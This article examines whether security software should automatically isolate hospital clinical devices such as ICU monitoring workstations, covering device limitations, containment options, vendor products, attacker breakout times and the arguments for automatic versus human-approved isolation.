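# Automated isolation of medical devices by AI security systems

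## How clinical devices, hospital networks and automated defences work

Automated isolation of medical devices means letting security software cut some or all of a clinical device's connections to a hospital network, without a person's approval, when the software's analysis suggests an attack. The aim is to stop the attack from spreading to or from the device. A clinical device is any equipment or software that staff use to monitor, diagnose or treat patients, such as an infusion pump, a bedside monitor, a ventilator, a scanner, or the workstation that runs a scanner. Isolation is the strongest form of containment, which is any action that limits an attack's spread. Security software already isolates office computers this way, but the decision is harder in a hospital because the suspected device may be in use for a patient's care.

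Suppose that at 3 a.m. an alert appears for a workstation in an intensive care unit. The workstation collects heart rhythms, oxygen levels and alarms from a dozen bedside monitors and shows them on one screen at the nurses' station. It has just contacted an internet address for the first time and is now trying to open shared folders on machines elsewhere in the hospital. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts or disables systems and demands payment, often spreads this way. The security operations centre, the in-house or hired team that watches alerts and responds to attacks, has one analyst on shift. Software could cut the workstation off before she has worked out what it is for. Doing so may protect the rest of the hospital if the alert is right, but it also blanks the central screen. The bedside monitors still sound their alarms, but there may be nobody in the room. Evangelos Markatos,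 a computer scientist at the University of Crete, says in Help Net Security's *Slow security in a hospital doesn’t stop attackers, it stops doctors* (2026) that a bedside monitor may look to an analyst like one more compromised device, while the nurse may depend on it for the first warning that a patient is in trouble.

### Why clinical devices are hard to protect

Clinical devices often allow neither of the usual defences for an office computer, which are installing the latest security fixes and installing a security agent. A security agent is a program that monitors the machine from inside and can carry out commands such as isolation.

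Connected medical devices are vulnerable partly because of their age. Sher Baig of the security company Cyber Salus put their working life at 15 to 20 years, much of it on outdated operating systems, according to *Infosecurity Europe*, Infosecurity Magazine's report from a trade conference in June 2026. Operating-system makers usually stop issuing fixes long before then. Arnett, in the hospital-engineering magazine *24x7*, quotes Axel Wirth of the device-security company MedCrypt, who ranks the operating system as the biggest risk in old devices because attackers have written so many tools against the common ones. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017, which could reach hospitals without being aimed at them, infected more than 200,000 Windows computers worldwide, including 1,200 diagnostic devices by Arnett's account.

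Medical equipment is slow and expensive to replace. Arnett reports that some single units cost $1 million to $2 million, some specialised devices have no quick substitute on the market, and hospitals cannot spare others for the days or weeks that a replacement takes. Updates can also cause problems, and Markatos points out that updating a 15-year-old device can disrupt care or void its safety certification. Claroty, a company that sells device security to hospitals, notes that fixing a weakness often requires guidance from the manufacturer. A hospital may therefore have to wait for the manufacturer before fixing a known flaw.

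Kayof (2026), in *Secure Healthcare Networks with Zero Trust Device Segmentation*, writes that most medical devices cannot run their own security software, known as an agent. Kayof works for Akamai, which sells the network-based alternative and so has an interest in the claim, but the other sources are consistent with it. The main exception is the clinical workstation. Many are ordinary Windows computers running a medical application, and some can take an agent if the manufacturer allows it. The machine in the intensive care unit is therefore one of the easier clinical devices to isolate, but isolating it is not among the safer choices.

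Hospitals also deliberately run looser access controls than most organisations, because a delay may hurt a patient. Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, interviewed in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), describes ward workstations that stay logged in for an entire shift and "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record immediately and leaves the audit for later. The same risk of delay applies to a security tool that locks people out.

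The remaining option is to protect the network around the device. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, written for Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, Lee (2026) expects AI tools to keep finding flaws that are difficult or effectively impossible to patch. To compensate, Lee recommends close monitoring, filtering firewalls and segmentation, which means dividing a network in advance into zones with restricted traffic between them. One of Arnett's interviewees suggests giving old devices their own zone and letting through only the traffic they need, so that problems elsewhere do not reach an MRI scanner, for example.

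Intruders rarely start at the medical device. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* (Wasserman and Wasserman, 2022), a review for readers outside the security profession, describes the usual course of an attack. The attacker gets in, often through an unsuspecting user, then searches the network for account details, patient records and connections to medical devices. The attacker also studies normal traffic to avoid notice, and only then steals or alters data or shuts systems down. On a network with few internal barriers, an attack that begins when a billing clerk opens an email can reach the intensive care unit. Segmentation limits this spread by dividing the network in advance, whereas isolation cuts off a particular device during the attack, when it may be in use.

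### Local therapy and networked function

The effect of losing a network connection depends on whether a device does its work locally. An infusion pump uses its own motor and processor to deliver a drug at the rate a nurse has programmed, and a ventilator moves air without using the network. Both may use a connection for other purposes, such as sending readings to the patient's record or receiving updated dose limits. If the connection is lost, the therapy normally continues, but staff have to record readings by hand and may lose a remote alarm.

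The workstation that feeds the central screen cannot work without the network, because it gathers signals from other machines. Neither can the system that delivers laboratory results, which, in Markatos's example, an emergency physician may need within minutes to choose a treatment. Many devices keep some functions offline and lose others. A CT scanner can usually still take images, but a radiologist in another building cannot read them until someone restores the link or finds another way to move the files.

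The effect of disconnecting a device depends on more than its type. Losing the network matters little for a bedside monitor that a nurse can see, but for an identical monitor in a closed side room, the central screen may be the only display anyone is watching. The effect also depends heavily on the fallback, which is the manual or local way of continuing care when a device or its connection is lost, and on whether there are enough staff to use it at night.

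### From detection to action

An automated defence works in three steps: detection, decision and action. Detection uses software agents where they exist, sensors that passively copy network traffic, and the logs that computers and applications keep. For devices that cannot run agents, a hospital has to rely on network traffic.

A common technique compares current behaviour with a baseline. Help Net Security's *Scanner flags odd logins and API spikes without rescanning weeks of logs* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which a security team picks a reference period, such as the previous 30 days, and the software flags values that have never appeared before or activity far above its usual level. Medical devices suit this technique in one respect, because the interview with Preuveneers describes them as odd but predictable. A pump that contacts the same server at the same interval for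 years produces very regular network traffic.

However, a baseline can miss a problem that existed before it was recorded. In early 2025, Arnett reports, US authorities found that the built-in software of the Contec CMS8000 patient monitor contained a backdoor and a fixed internet address, registered to a Chinese university, that the devices tried to contact. A detector trained only on that monitor's own past behaviour could have treated those attempts as normal, because the monitor had made them from the start.

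In the decision stage, the software uses alerts to decide which machines are compromised. According to Microsoft, automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security products, first combines related signals from computers, user accounts, email and applications into a single incident. It then identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls and acts on them. Microsoft says it holds containment actions to a confidence level of 99% or higher, by which it means precision, the share of alerts that are true. The figure comes from the company's own production data and is not specific to hospitals, where precision would also depend on how rare real attacks are on a given type of device.

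Automated isolation can be quick. In August 2026, Microsoft published a timeline of an attack on an office computer at QNET, a direct-selling company. The software decided to isolate 102 seconds after two detectors fired, began the procedure 14 seconds later and finished it in another 12. The whole process took 128 seconds, mostly spent correlating the alerts, and the security team took no action. This is a single case chosen by the seller, and the 128 seconds are counted from the first alert, not the break-in. It still gives an idea of how quickly a person would have to approve each step to avoid adding much delay.

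### The containment actions

Isolation is one of several available actions. The table lists them roughly from least to most disruptive, though the order can change with the setting.

| Action | What it does | What still works | How staff reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Notifies the security operations centre | Everything, the attack included | Nothing to reverse |
| Block one traffic flow | Stops one kind of connection, such as file sharing, or one outside address | All other traffic, so the central screen normally keeps its feed | Remove the block or let it expire |
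| Restrict to an allowed list | Permits listed or usual connections and refuses the rest | Routine clinical traffic, if the list is complete | Lift the restriction |
| Move to a quarantine network | Reassigns the device to a zone with few routes out | Local functions and any service that the zone admits; live feeds usually stop | Return the device to its old zone and check that it reconnects |
| Isolate the host | Makes the device itself refuse nearly all traffic | Local functions and the link to the security service | Send a release command from the security console |
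| Disable an account | Suspends a person's or a program's login | Devices stay connected, but nobody can sign in with that account | Re-enable the account and sign in again |
| Shut the switch port | Turns off the network socket that serves the device | Local functions only; remote investigation over that cable stops too | Turn the port back on at the switch |
| Cut a whole segment | Blocks traffic into and out of a zone, such as an entire unit | Local functions and, usually, traffic inside the zone | Reopen the boundary, ideally after checking the devices inside |

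The milder actions require the software to separate the attack from the device's work. Darktrace, a British security company, lists several such actions in its product. If the alert concerns suspicious file sharing, the software may block only the network port that file sharing uses. A stronger setting, which the company calls enforcing a "pattern of life", permits only connections that are normal for that device or a group of similar ones. In the intensive care unit, either action might stop the workstation from reaching other machines' folders while the monitors' signals keep arriving. But a list of allowed connections built from past behaviour can also block a rare but legitimate one, such as a manufacturer's engineer connecting to make a repair.

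Host isolation can be full or selective. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* explains that full isolation leaves the computer connected to Microsoft's security service and little else, while selective isolation also keeps connections that the customer has named beforehand, which could include the feed from the bedside monitors. According to *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, the documentation of Red Canary, a company that runs responses for its customers, a request for selective isolation becomes full isolation if no exception rules exist, so an analyst could fully isolate a computer without meaning to.

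A device without an agent cannot isolate itself, so Microsoft's software instructs computers that do run the agent to block all traffic to and from it. The instruction can take up to five minutes to reach them. The suspect device can still communicate with machines that lack the agent, which in a hospital may include many of the other clinical devices. The effect on a pump or monitor would depend on whether the server it reports to runs the agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, attack disruption can also automatically block a malicious network address belonging to a device that the software has not discovered or does not manage. Even if a hospital excludes its clinical devices from automatic isolation, computers running the agent could therefore still block one of them.

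Microsoft has a narrower action for what it calls critical assets. This action blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic so that the machine can keep working. Microsoft's examples are the servers that handle logins and network addresses. They do not include clinical equipment, although the same approach would suit a central monitoring workstation.

Action against an account affects people instead of machines. In Microsoft's terms, disabling a user suspends the account, while containing a user leaves the account active but makes protected computers refuse certain kinds of connection from it. The software lifts an automatic containment within five days, and a security team can lift it sooner. Disabling an account that one clerk uses could disrupt little, but the disruption could be much greater if a ward shares the account or a clinical application uses it to fetch data.

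Releasing a computer from isolation can take more than pressing the release button. Microsoft warns that computers that reach the internet through a web proxy, an intermediary server common in large organisations, might not recover from full isolation. A script can force the release of a machine that stops responding, but it runs only on certain recent versions of Windows 10 and 11, so it may not work on an old clinical workstation. If a computer is offline when the isolation command is sent, the software keeps trying for up to three days, so the computer may be isolated when someone switches it back on for a new patient. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing one physical computer, blocks the traffic of all of them.

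### Rules, learned detectors and agents

Products combine several sorts of automation, which fail in different ways. The oldest is the fixed rule. Security teams write such rules into playbooks, which *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (Huang, Robin and colleagues, 2025) describes as procedural checklists of steps and actions. A playbook might specify that when a workstation shows signs of ransomware, the software isolates it and pages the analyst on duty. Staff can read such a rule in advance and object to it. However, a rule covers only the situations its author foresaw, and *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research, describes hard-coded defences as easy for modern attacks to get past.

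Learned anomaly detectors infer normal behaviour from data, so they can catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for. How well this carries over to medical devices is uncertain. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained a detector on behaviour traces from industrial and medical devices and tested it on 22,698 traces. Trained on pooled data, the model found 99.3% of the anomalies. Hospitals often cannot pool data for privacy reasons, so Villegas-Ch also tested federated training, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model settings. The model then found only 53.0% of anomalies overall and 29.0% in the medical data. It still ranked anomalous traces above normal ones almost perfectly, but its scores were poorly calibrated, so many anomalies did not trigger alarms. This is one study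 on assembled datasets rather than a live ward, but it suggests that a detector's high score on general network data is weak evidence of how well it would work on infusion pumps.

Researchers have also built agents that learn which response to choose, as well as what to flag. Vyas and colleagues stress that these agents plan a sequence of moves, accepting a disadvantage now for a better position later. The agents train mostly in simulated networks. Huang and colleagues object that the simulations treat a response, such as restoring a machine to a known good state, as a single action, when the real procedure has many steps that differ from system to system. They also note that popular learned models give no reason for a particular action, which makes them hard to supervise. Without a reason, a nurse would also find it hard to learn why a screen had gone dark.

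Language-model agents are the most recent addition. When an alert arrives, they search the logs, reconstruct what happened and judge whether a person needs to look. Scanner, the company behind the baseline tool above, says that agents now run 98% of the queries on its platform. The agents use these queries to investigate, but their verdicts can also trigger a playbook that isolates a device. A single product may combine most of these methods. Microsoft says its attack disruption feature uses graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

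How much freedom a system has to act is separate from how it reaches its verdict. Huang and colleagues distinguish three levels of freedom. An automated system needs a human to start it and follows fixed rules, an autonomic system adapts and manages itself under limited human oversight, and an autonomous system operates without human intervention. Sellers use these terms more loosely. Darktrace, for example, calls its product autonomous, but customers can confine it to certain hours, devices or events, which would make it autonomic under the stricter definition. The broader term "automated response" covers any containment action that software takes without a person approving that particular action, whichever method produced the verdict.

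### What makers offer hospitals in 2026

The products on sale cover most of this range and are described here according to their makers' claims. Microsoft introduced automatic device isolation as a preview feature in May 2026. The company says isolation applies only to workstations running its agent and expires after a limited time, and that operators can release a machine sooner. It is a general business product, and a hospital can exempt devices, although Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection. Microsoft also warns that exempting a group of devices affects their automated investigation, so a hospital may not be able to turn off isolation alone and keep the investigation unchanged.

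Darktrace offers hospitals a version of its software that it says can respond without disrupting clinical operations. In human confirmation mode, its response tool recommends an action and waits for approval. The tool can also act on its own, which the company calls the ideal end state. Darktrace says many customers move from human confirmation to autonomous action within weeks.

Other makers put more emphasis on identifying the devices. In *Secure medical devices without disrupting care*, CrowdStrike promises to find medical devices on a network and rank threats by clinical impact. In *Falcon for XIoT Extends Asset Protection to Healthcare Environments*, it announced a beta version of a sensor that blocks malicious actions before they affect patients. Claroty passes its identification of each device to the hospital's network access control, which determines what may connect and to which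 zone, so that permissions match the device's function and risk. Akamai says its software can isolate intensive care systems without friction or downtime.

*KLAS Healthcare IoT Security 2026* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a market survey by the research company KLAS, which found that hospitals are no longer satisfied with only seeing their devices and want automated fixes and strong segmentation. But a product may correctly identify an infusion pump and its risk level, yet have no information on whether the pump is in a cupboard or maintaining a patient's blood pressure.

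### Four views on how far to automate

Disagreement about these tools comes down to four positions:

- Software should isolate clinical devices automatically, because an attack can spread through a hospital faster than people can respond to it.
- A person should make the decision for any clinical device, because the software cannot judge what a disconnection would do to the patient.
- Software may act alone if it makes a proportionate response, the least disruptive action that suffices against the threat, given what the device is doing for a patient.
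- Hospitals should first make disconnection safe, through segmentation and rehearsed fallbacks, so that a mistaken isolation does little harm whoever or whatever orders it.

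## The case for isolating devices automatically

People who want software to isolate clinical devices without approval argue that staff may respond too slowly. They say an attacker who controls one machine can reach others within minutes, including servers that the whole hospital depends on, and at night a hospital may have nobody able to respond that quickly. Leaving a compromised workstation connected does not make it safe for patients either, since whoever controls it can encrypt it, switch it off or change what it displays. If the intensive care unit is going to lose its central screen anyway, it is better to lose it early, while the rest of the hospital still works. They conclude that software should isolate devices first and people should review the decision afterwards, because only software can act early enough.

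Supporters of automatic isolation accept that a wrong disconnection can hurt someone. ReliaQuest, a company that sells automated response to hospitals, calls hospitals' caution justified, giving the example of a security engineer who disables one shared account and locks clinicians out of medication dispensing at twelve sites. But it argues that attackers count on this caution, because they keep moving while staff make phone calls and collect approvals. The company asks whether patients are at greater risk from a well-governed automatic response within minutes or from a human response hours after the attacker has reached clinical systems.

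Incident investigations support the claim that one machine endangers the rest. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of cases at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that ransomware groups in 2025 targeted backups, login systems and the software that runs virtual machines. By encrypting the underlying storage, they could disable every virtual machine on it at once. A hospital that runs its laboratory, pharmacy and imaging applications on shared hardware could lose all of them this way. The workstation in intensive care would be worth isolating even if it held nothing valuable, as long as an attacker could reach that hardware from it.

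### Autonomous defence as a necessity

The general argument comes from research on autonomous cyber defence, most of it done without hospitals in mind. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *Autonomous Cyberdefense Introduces Risk*, argue that human operators may be unable to respond in real time to an attack such as spreading ransomware, and that the damage is done by the time they find and repair the breach. They conclude that autonomous defences become essential, especially where human-only defences cannot practically, or at all, provide the necessary speed, effort and accuracy. This is an argument against purely manual defence, and it does not follow that software must take every action alone. Whether human-only defence is too slow for a particular hospital device depends on how fast attacks spread there and how fast staff can respond.

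In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, Kott (2023) goes further and calls autonomy "a necessity, not luxury". The chapter introduces a type of software agent that grew out of a NATO research project. Kott argues first that there are too few human experts to defend the growing number of systems. Malware may also cut or fake the communications between a machine and the remote team watching it, so the team cannot see or stop the attack. And some events happen too fast for people to respond, such as an attacker taking control of a car at high speed. The point about communications applies fairly directly to a hospital that hires an outside team to monitor its network, because the team could lose sight of the network just as an attack begins.

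Kott also doubts that a human supervisor would help, comparing the supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian steps out. The passenger has been driving less than the system and is probably less alert. Kott thinks a human is even less likely to help in cyber defence, because network events are too numerous and too fast for people to follow. Kott would instead have people set the agent's goals and limits in advance, test it, and adjust it after watching how it behaves. In a hospital, clinicians would help write the isolation rules beforehand, and the system would isolate devices at night without anyone approving each case.

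Both works concede that such software can do harm. Ligo and colleagues list functional, safety, security, ethical and moral consequences. In the intensive care unit, a blank central screen would be a functional harm, and a missed alarm would be a safety harm. To start a discussion of how to manage the risk, they consider the agent's training, feedback to its algorithms and constraints on what it may do. Kott says that nothing can guarantee that an agent will never break the computer it defends, and that users have to weigh this risk against the losses if the agent does nothing.

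Kott's agent is also meant to do more than isolate machines. It should anticipate the side effects of its actions, compare several plans and, in exceptional cases, contact a human or switch to a fail-safe mode. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged autonomous defence agents rudimentary and incomplete compared with the complexity of real networks, though its assessment predates the current generation of AI models. Isolation itself does not require a sophisticated agent, and Kott would allow simple "condition-action" rules when time is short. But a simple rule does not forecast side effects, and that forecast is the part of the design that would protect a patient.

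### How fast attackers spread

The usual measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, the interval between first access to a network and the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and a fastest case of four minutes. The two companies draw on different customers, so their similar averages are some reason to trust the order of magnitude.

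Other companies time different parts of an attack. Sophos (2026) found that attackers took 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls logins and permissions on many office networks. Mandiant timed the hand-off from the criminals who break in to a second group that carries out the main operation, such as a ransomware attack.

| Source | Start and end of the interval | Result for 2025 | Cases |
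|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to movement onto another system | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | Criminal intrusions, all sectors |
| ReliaQuest | First compromise to movement onto another system | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes | Its customers' incidents |
| Sophos | Entry to the Active Directory server | 3.4 hours | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Kutscher | First access to hand-off to a second group | Median 22 seconds, against more than 8 hours in 2022 | Mandiant investigations that involved a hand-off |

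The 22-second figure is the most striking but the least relevant, because it does not measure how soon the second group reaches another machine. Google Cloud (2026), Mandiant's parent business, writes that the figure makes "human-speed triage obsolete", but Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, which lets the second group start work immediately. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, from Help Net Security, reports that this pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

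It is uncertain how well the other figures describe hospitals. Health care made up 6.35% of the Sophos cases (about 42 of 661), and more than half of the organisations had 250 employees or fewer, so most were smaller than a typical hospital. An attacker's speed in a hospital would also depend on how the hospital's network is segmented.

Breakout time also starts when the attacker gets in, but a response can't start until there is an alert. If the alert comes 20 minutes after entry, a defender facing an average attack has about nine minutes left, and automation could determine whether the response comes in time. If the alert comes days later, even immediate isolation is too late to prevent the first spread. Kutscher reports a median of 14 days before discovery across all Mandiant cases, up from 11. Espionage and fraudulent North Korean IT workers, with a median of 122 days, account for many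 of the long cases. Sophos gives a median of three days. Fast isolation helps most in attacks that set off a reliable alert early, and these averages don't measure how common such attacks are.

Human response appears to be slower than breakout. ReliaQuest's page for hospitals gives the health sector's average time to contain an attack as 2 hours 47 minutes, nearly six times CrowdStrike's average breakout time. A separate ReliaQuest announcement gives an average of 16 hours for manual response. The figures cover different groups, and ReliaQuest sells automated response, so the size of the gap is doubtful. It is more believable that people are slower than attackers, since someone has to notice the alert, investigate it and often find somebody with authority to act.

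### Nights and weekends

Sophos also found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware and carried out 79% of data theft outside business hours. The sample covers organisations in 70 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). These percentages are weaker evidence that attackers wait for staff to go home than they appear, because most of the week falls outside business hours. If business hours make up 40 of the week's 168 hours, 76% of attacks launched at random times would fall outside them. The ransomware figure is somewhat higher than that, and the data-theft figure is only just higher.

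Most of the week is outside business hours, so most attacks will arrive then even if attackers do not plan it, and the case for automation does not depend on their intentions. Whether a hospital has security staff on duty matters more, but the evidence on this is thinner. ReliaQuest describes overnight analysts who are stretched across too many tools and lack the context to decide alone at 3 a.m., and one provider with no overnight security operations centre. Neither description shows how many hospitals lack cover, and the argument is weaker for a hospital with a well-staffed night team.

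### What AI changed in 2026

The speed figures for 2025 predate Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies so they could fix flaws in critical software, then released models of the same class publicly on June 9, 2026. Jason Elrod, security chief of MultiCare Health System, told Digital Health Insights that health care, like nearly all critical infrastructure, "is not prepared for the speed, velocity, depth and impact" of what is coming.

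Weiss of Health-ISAC, an organisation that health companies use to share information about threats, comes closest to making the case for automation. In the organisation's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, he says that AI-assisted attacks "will outpace human scale defense unless we change how we operate". He worries most about rapid, coordinated outages that affect patient care across a large area. Hospitals hit at the same time could not easily take one another's patients, so each would have more reason to stop an attack early.

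Other leaders drew different practical conclusions. Denise Anderson, Health-ISAC's chief executive, expects Mythos to speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws exponentially. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, she advises installing fixes faster and planning to take devices offline to do so. Staff can schedule these disconnections around patients, so her advice doesn't directly support sudden isolation by software. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, says the new models "fundamentally changed" the threat, MedTech Dive reports. CHAI has convened a working group to publish guidance by the end of 2026. The working group includes the security chiefs of Johns Hopkins Health System and Boston Children's Hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *8 health system leaders to craft frontier AI cybersecurity playbooks*.

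There is some evidence that attacks became faster in 2026, but it mostly concerns how quickly attackers first break in. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) covers flaws for which a working demonstration of an attack had been published, and 88% of the exploitation that the company observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the demonstration. Old medical devices that cannot receive fixes would be exposed to such attacks, and a hospital might have to rely more on containment. The same report describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Such groups took the data from online applications and did not have to move between machines, so isolating a device would not have stopped them.

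Analysts disagree about how much of this acceleration is due to AI. ReliaQuest attributes the shorter breakout times to automation and AI and says that 80% of ransomware groups use one or both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. That judgement covers the year before Mythos and may already be out of date. But if ordinary failures still let most attackers in, a hospital could also gain time by fixing them.

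### Who sells automatic containment, and who uses it

The companies that publish the speed figures also sell protection against fast attacks. They collect the data while responding to attacks on their customers, so their commercial interest does not make the figures false, but it does affect which ones they promote, as Google Cloud's use of the 22-second figure suggests.

Microsoft and Darktrace, whose products can already isolate machines without approval, sell to businesses of all kinds. ReliaQuest argues for automatic isolation in hospitals specifically. It recommends starting with alerts that leave little doubt, such as a confirmed connection to an attacker's control server or a verified pattern of data theft. In these cases, ReliaQuest says software should contain the machine "with no approval gate", because it believes waiting is always riskier than acting.

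Its method also gives the software lists of the machines and accounts that matter clinically, including emergency department computers, devices connected to intensive care and the accounts of attending physicians. If a billing workstation shows signs of compromise, the software isolates it immediately. If a clinically critical system shows the same signs, the software investigates, assembles the evidence and leaves the decision on containment to a person. The software also records when staff override it and uses those records in later recommendations.

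ReliaQuest's example is an unnamed mid-size behavioural health provider in several US states. The provider first introduced automatic playbooks for cases where ReliaQuest says immediate containment is correct "regardless of asset type", then added the lists of critical systems. Average containment time is now about 12 minutes, well below CrowdStrike's average breakout time. ReliaQuest does not report how many isolations were mistaken or whether any interrupted care. The example is also weak evidence about intensive care units, because a behavioural health provider treats mental illness and addiction and would normally have few ventilators or infusion pumps.

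The account also leaves unclear whether the first rules, which apply to every type of machine, override the lists, which reserve decisions about critical machines for humans. A hospital would need to know which applies when the intensive care workstation contacts a known attacker's server. If the lists take precedence, even this vendor does not isolate such devices automatically.

### Whether the argument carries over to clinical devices

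The main objection is that the argument rests on assumptions about office computers. Suppose that an analyst will reach the right decision after some delay and can reverse a mistaken isolation. Isolating at once is better if the chance that the alert is true, multiplied by the harm an attack would do during the delay, exceeds the harm of being disconnected for that long. Disconnecting an office computer may only lose somebody an hour's work, so even a doubtful alert may justify it, but if a central monitoring screen goes dark, a patient may deteriorate unseen. If the alert has an even chance of being true, the expected damage from a real attack during the delay must be more than twice the harm of disconnection to justify isolation. Advocates can reply that this damage may be very large, and later evidence linking ransomware to patient deaths is relevant to estimating it.

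A lack of night staff is also an argument both for and against automatic isolation. A hospital with nobody to approve an isolation at 3 a.m. may have nobody to reverse a mistaken one, and the device could stay disconnected until morning. An automatic time limit, like the one Microsoft says it applies, reduces this problem, but a limit measured in hours could still be a long time for a patient in intensive care.

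The objection applies less to Kott's version because it deals with vehicles and other machines whose failure can kill people. But Kott assumes that no competent person is present and that the agent can predict the effects of its actions. In a hospital, a nurse is often near the device and could switch to a fallback if warned, but usually cannot judge the alert. The security software usually does not know the patient's condition.

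Advocates reply that hospitals can exempt devices, as ReliaQuest's lists and the exclusions in Microsoft's product show. This answers the objection only for devices on the list. A workstation that was moved to intensive care last month but is still labelled as an office computer could still be isolated automatically. Exempt devices may also be the ones that hospitals find hardest to patch, and an attacker who reaches one can keep using it while the software cleans up everything else. Exceptions also weaken the argument from speed, because a person must then decide whether to isolate the device, and a hospital may have no security staff on duty overnight, or none at all.

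Automation could still help in that case by isolating the machines around the exempt device. Intruders rarely start at a medical device, so software that quickly isolates a billing clerk's computer may stop an attack before it reaches intensive care. The speed argument is therefore strongest for the ordinary computers that make up much of a hospital's network. When a device is in use on a patient, delay can be harmful, but the speed argument doesn't establish that disconnecting the device would be less harmful.

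## The case for leaving clinical devices to human decision

Supporters of human decision accept software that watches the network, investigates alerts and recommends what to do. They need not object if it isolates a billing clerk's computer without asking. But they want a person with clinical knowledge to decide whether to disconnect a device in use on a patient. In the intensive care unit, the software would flag the workstation within seconds and show the analyst what it had found. She would phone the unit, and the nurse in charge would tell her whether anyone was relying on the central screen and whether there were enough staff to watch the bedside monitors instead. The analyst could isolate the workstation a few minutes later, with the nurses already at the beds.

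Those who want humans to decide whether to isolate clinical devices give three reasons. The software cannot observe the patient, the hospital may not be free to alter a device without involving its manufacturer, and disconnecting a device is certain to interrupt something when the attack is only suspected.

### What the software cannot see

A security alert describes network traffic, programs and accounts. Whether it is safe to disconnect a workstation also depends on facts the alert doesn't include, such as how stable the patients are and how many nurses are on the unit. Software could get some of this information from other hospital systems. For example, a connected pump may report that it is delivering a drug. But the software would be unlikely to detect that the only nurse near a side room has just been called away.

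For this reason, professional guidance on device incidents starts with the effect on the patient. In November 2021 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released the *CSA Medical Device Incident Response Playbook*, by Christopher Frenz, who ran IT security at a New York hospital, and Brian Russell. The playbook sorts responses by the clinical impact of removing a device from the patient or the network, according to Healthcare IT News' *New playbook has in-depth tips for medical device cyber incident response*. On its page for the playbook, the Alliance calls it a starting point and asks clinical leaders to review and adapt it so that it is acceptable for patient care. Each hospital therefore still has to work out its own rules.

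*Prepare Now for Critical Device Security Incidents* (2022), an article for hospital risk managers, reports that Frenz and Russell consider loss of availability the highest risk for systems in clinical use. This is a reason to avoid careless isolation, which deliberately makes a device partly unavailable, but also slow containment, because ransomware makes devices unavailable too. The article also quotes Greg Murphy, then head of the device-security company Ordr, as saying that clinicians may be unable to do without a compromised MRI scanner and that the hospital might quarantine it instead. Asking clinicians about isolating a device can therefore lead to a milder action, not only to approval or refusal.

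A workshop in London in February 2023 gives some idea of what clinicians would add to isolation decisions. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* (Straw, Brass and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, whose 52 participants included 20 clinicians or other health professionals. Groups worked through fictional emergencies based on published cases, including a weekend attack that compromised drug-delivery systems and patient records. They decided whom to treat first based on technology's role in each patient's care, and gave priority to patients who depended on laboratory or imaging systems that might be compromised. A security tool that ranks machines by threat could not produce that order.

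The workshop also gives reason to doubt that a clinician could decide alone. Participants told Straw and colleagues that clinicians rarely suspect a device of failing, are often unfamiliar with the equipment and lack protocols for digital failures. One said that "99.9% of clinicians wouldn't expect a device to fail". A nurse whose central screen looks normal may therefore refuse to let it be isolated, even if the analyst has good evidence of an attack. The organisers recruited people with experience of digital health care, so staff on an ordinary ward may be less prepared. A sound decision seems to need both the analyst's knowledge of the threat and the nurse's knowledge of the patients, and combining them takes time.

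### The manufacturer's part

The US health department's security guidance for hospitals, *Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices* (HICP), calls it "ill-advised" to change a medical device's configuration without the manufacturer's support. A hospital that does so may void the warranty, incur legal liability or, at worst, harm the patient. The warning appears in the chapter on medical devices, which Compliancy Group's *Cybersecurity Practice #9* reproduces.

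The department is also wary of vulnerability scans, in which a program probes a machine for known flaws. It tells hospitals to be certain that a device is out of clinical use and not connected to a patient before scanning it, unless the manufacturer has approved the scan, because probing can disrupt the device. Office networks are scanned routinely, so the warning suggests that a security action that is harmless to a desktop computer may still disrupt a medical device.

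How far this advice applies to isolation depends on where the hospital cuts the connection. Host isolation changes how the workstation behaves and requires an agent that the manufacturer may not have cleared. Blocking traffic at a switch or firewall does not change the device's software. The department recommends a permanent version of this, segmenting medical devices from the rest of the network, but says hospitals should not limit a device's essential functions in the process. The central workstation's essential function is to receive signals from the bedside monitors, so a firewall rule that stopped them would conflict with that advice even if the workstation's software were unchanged.

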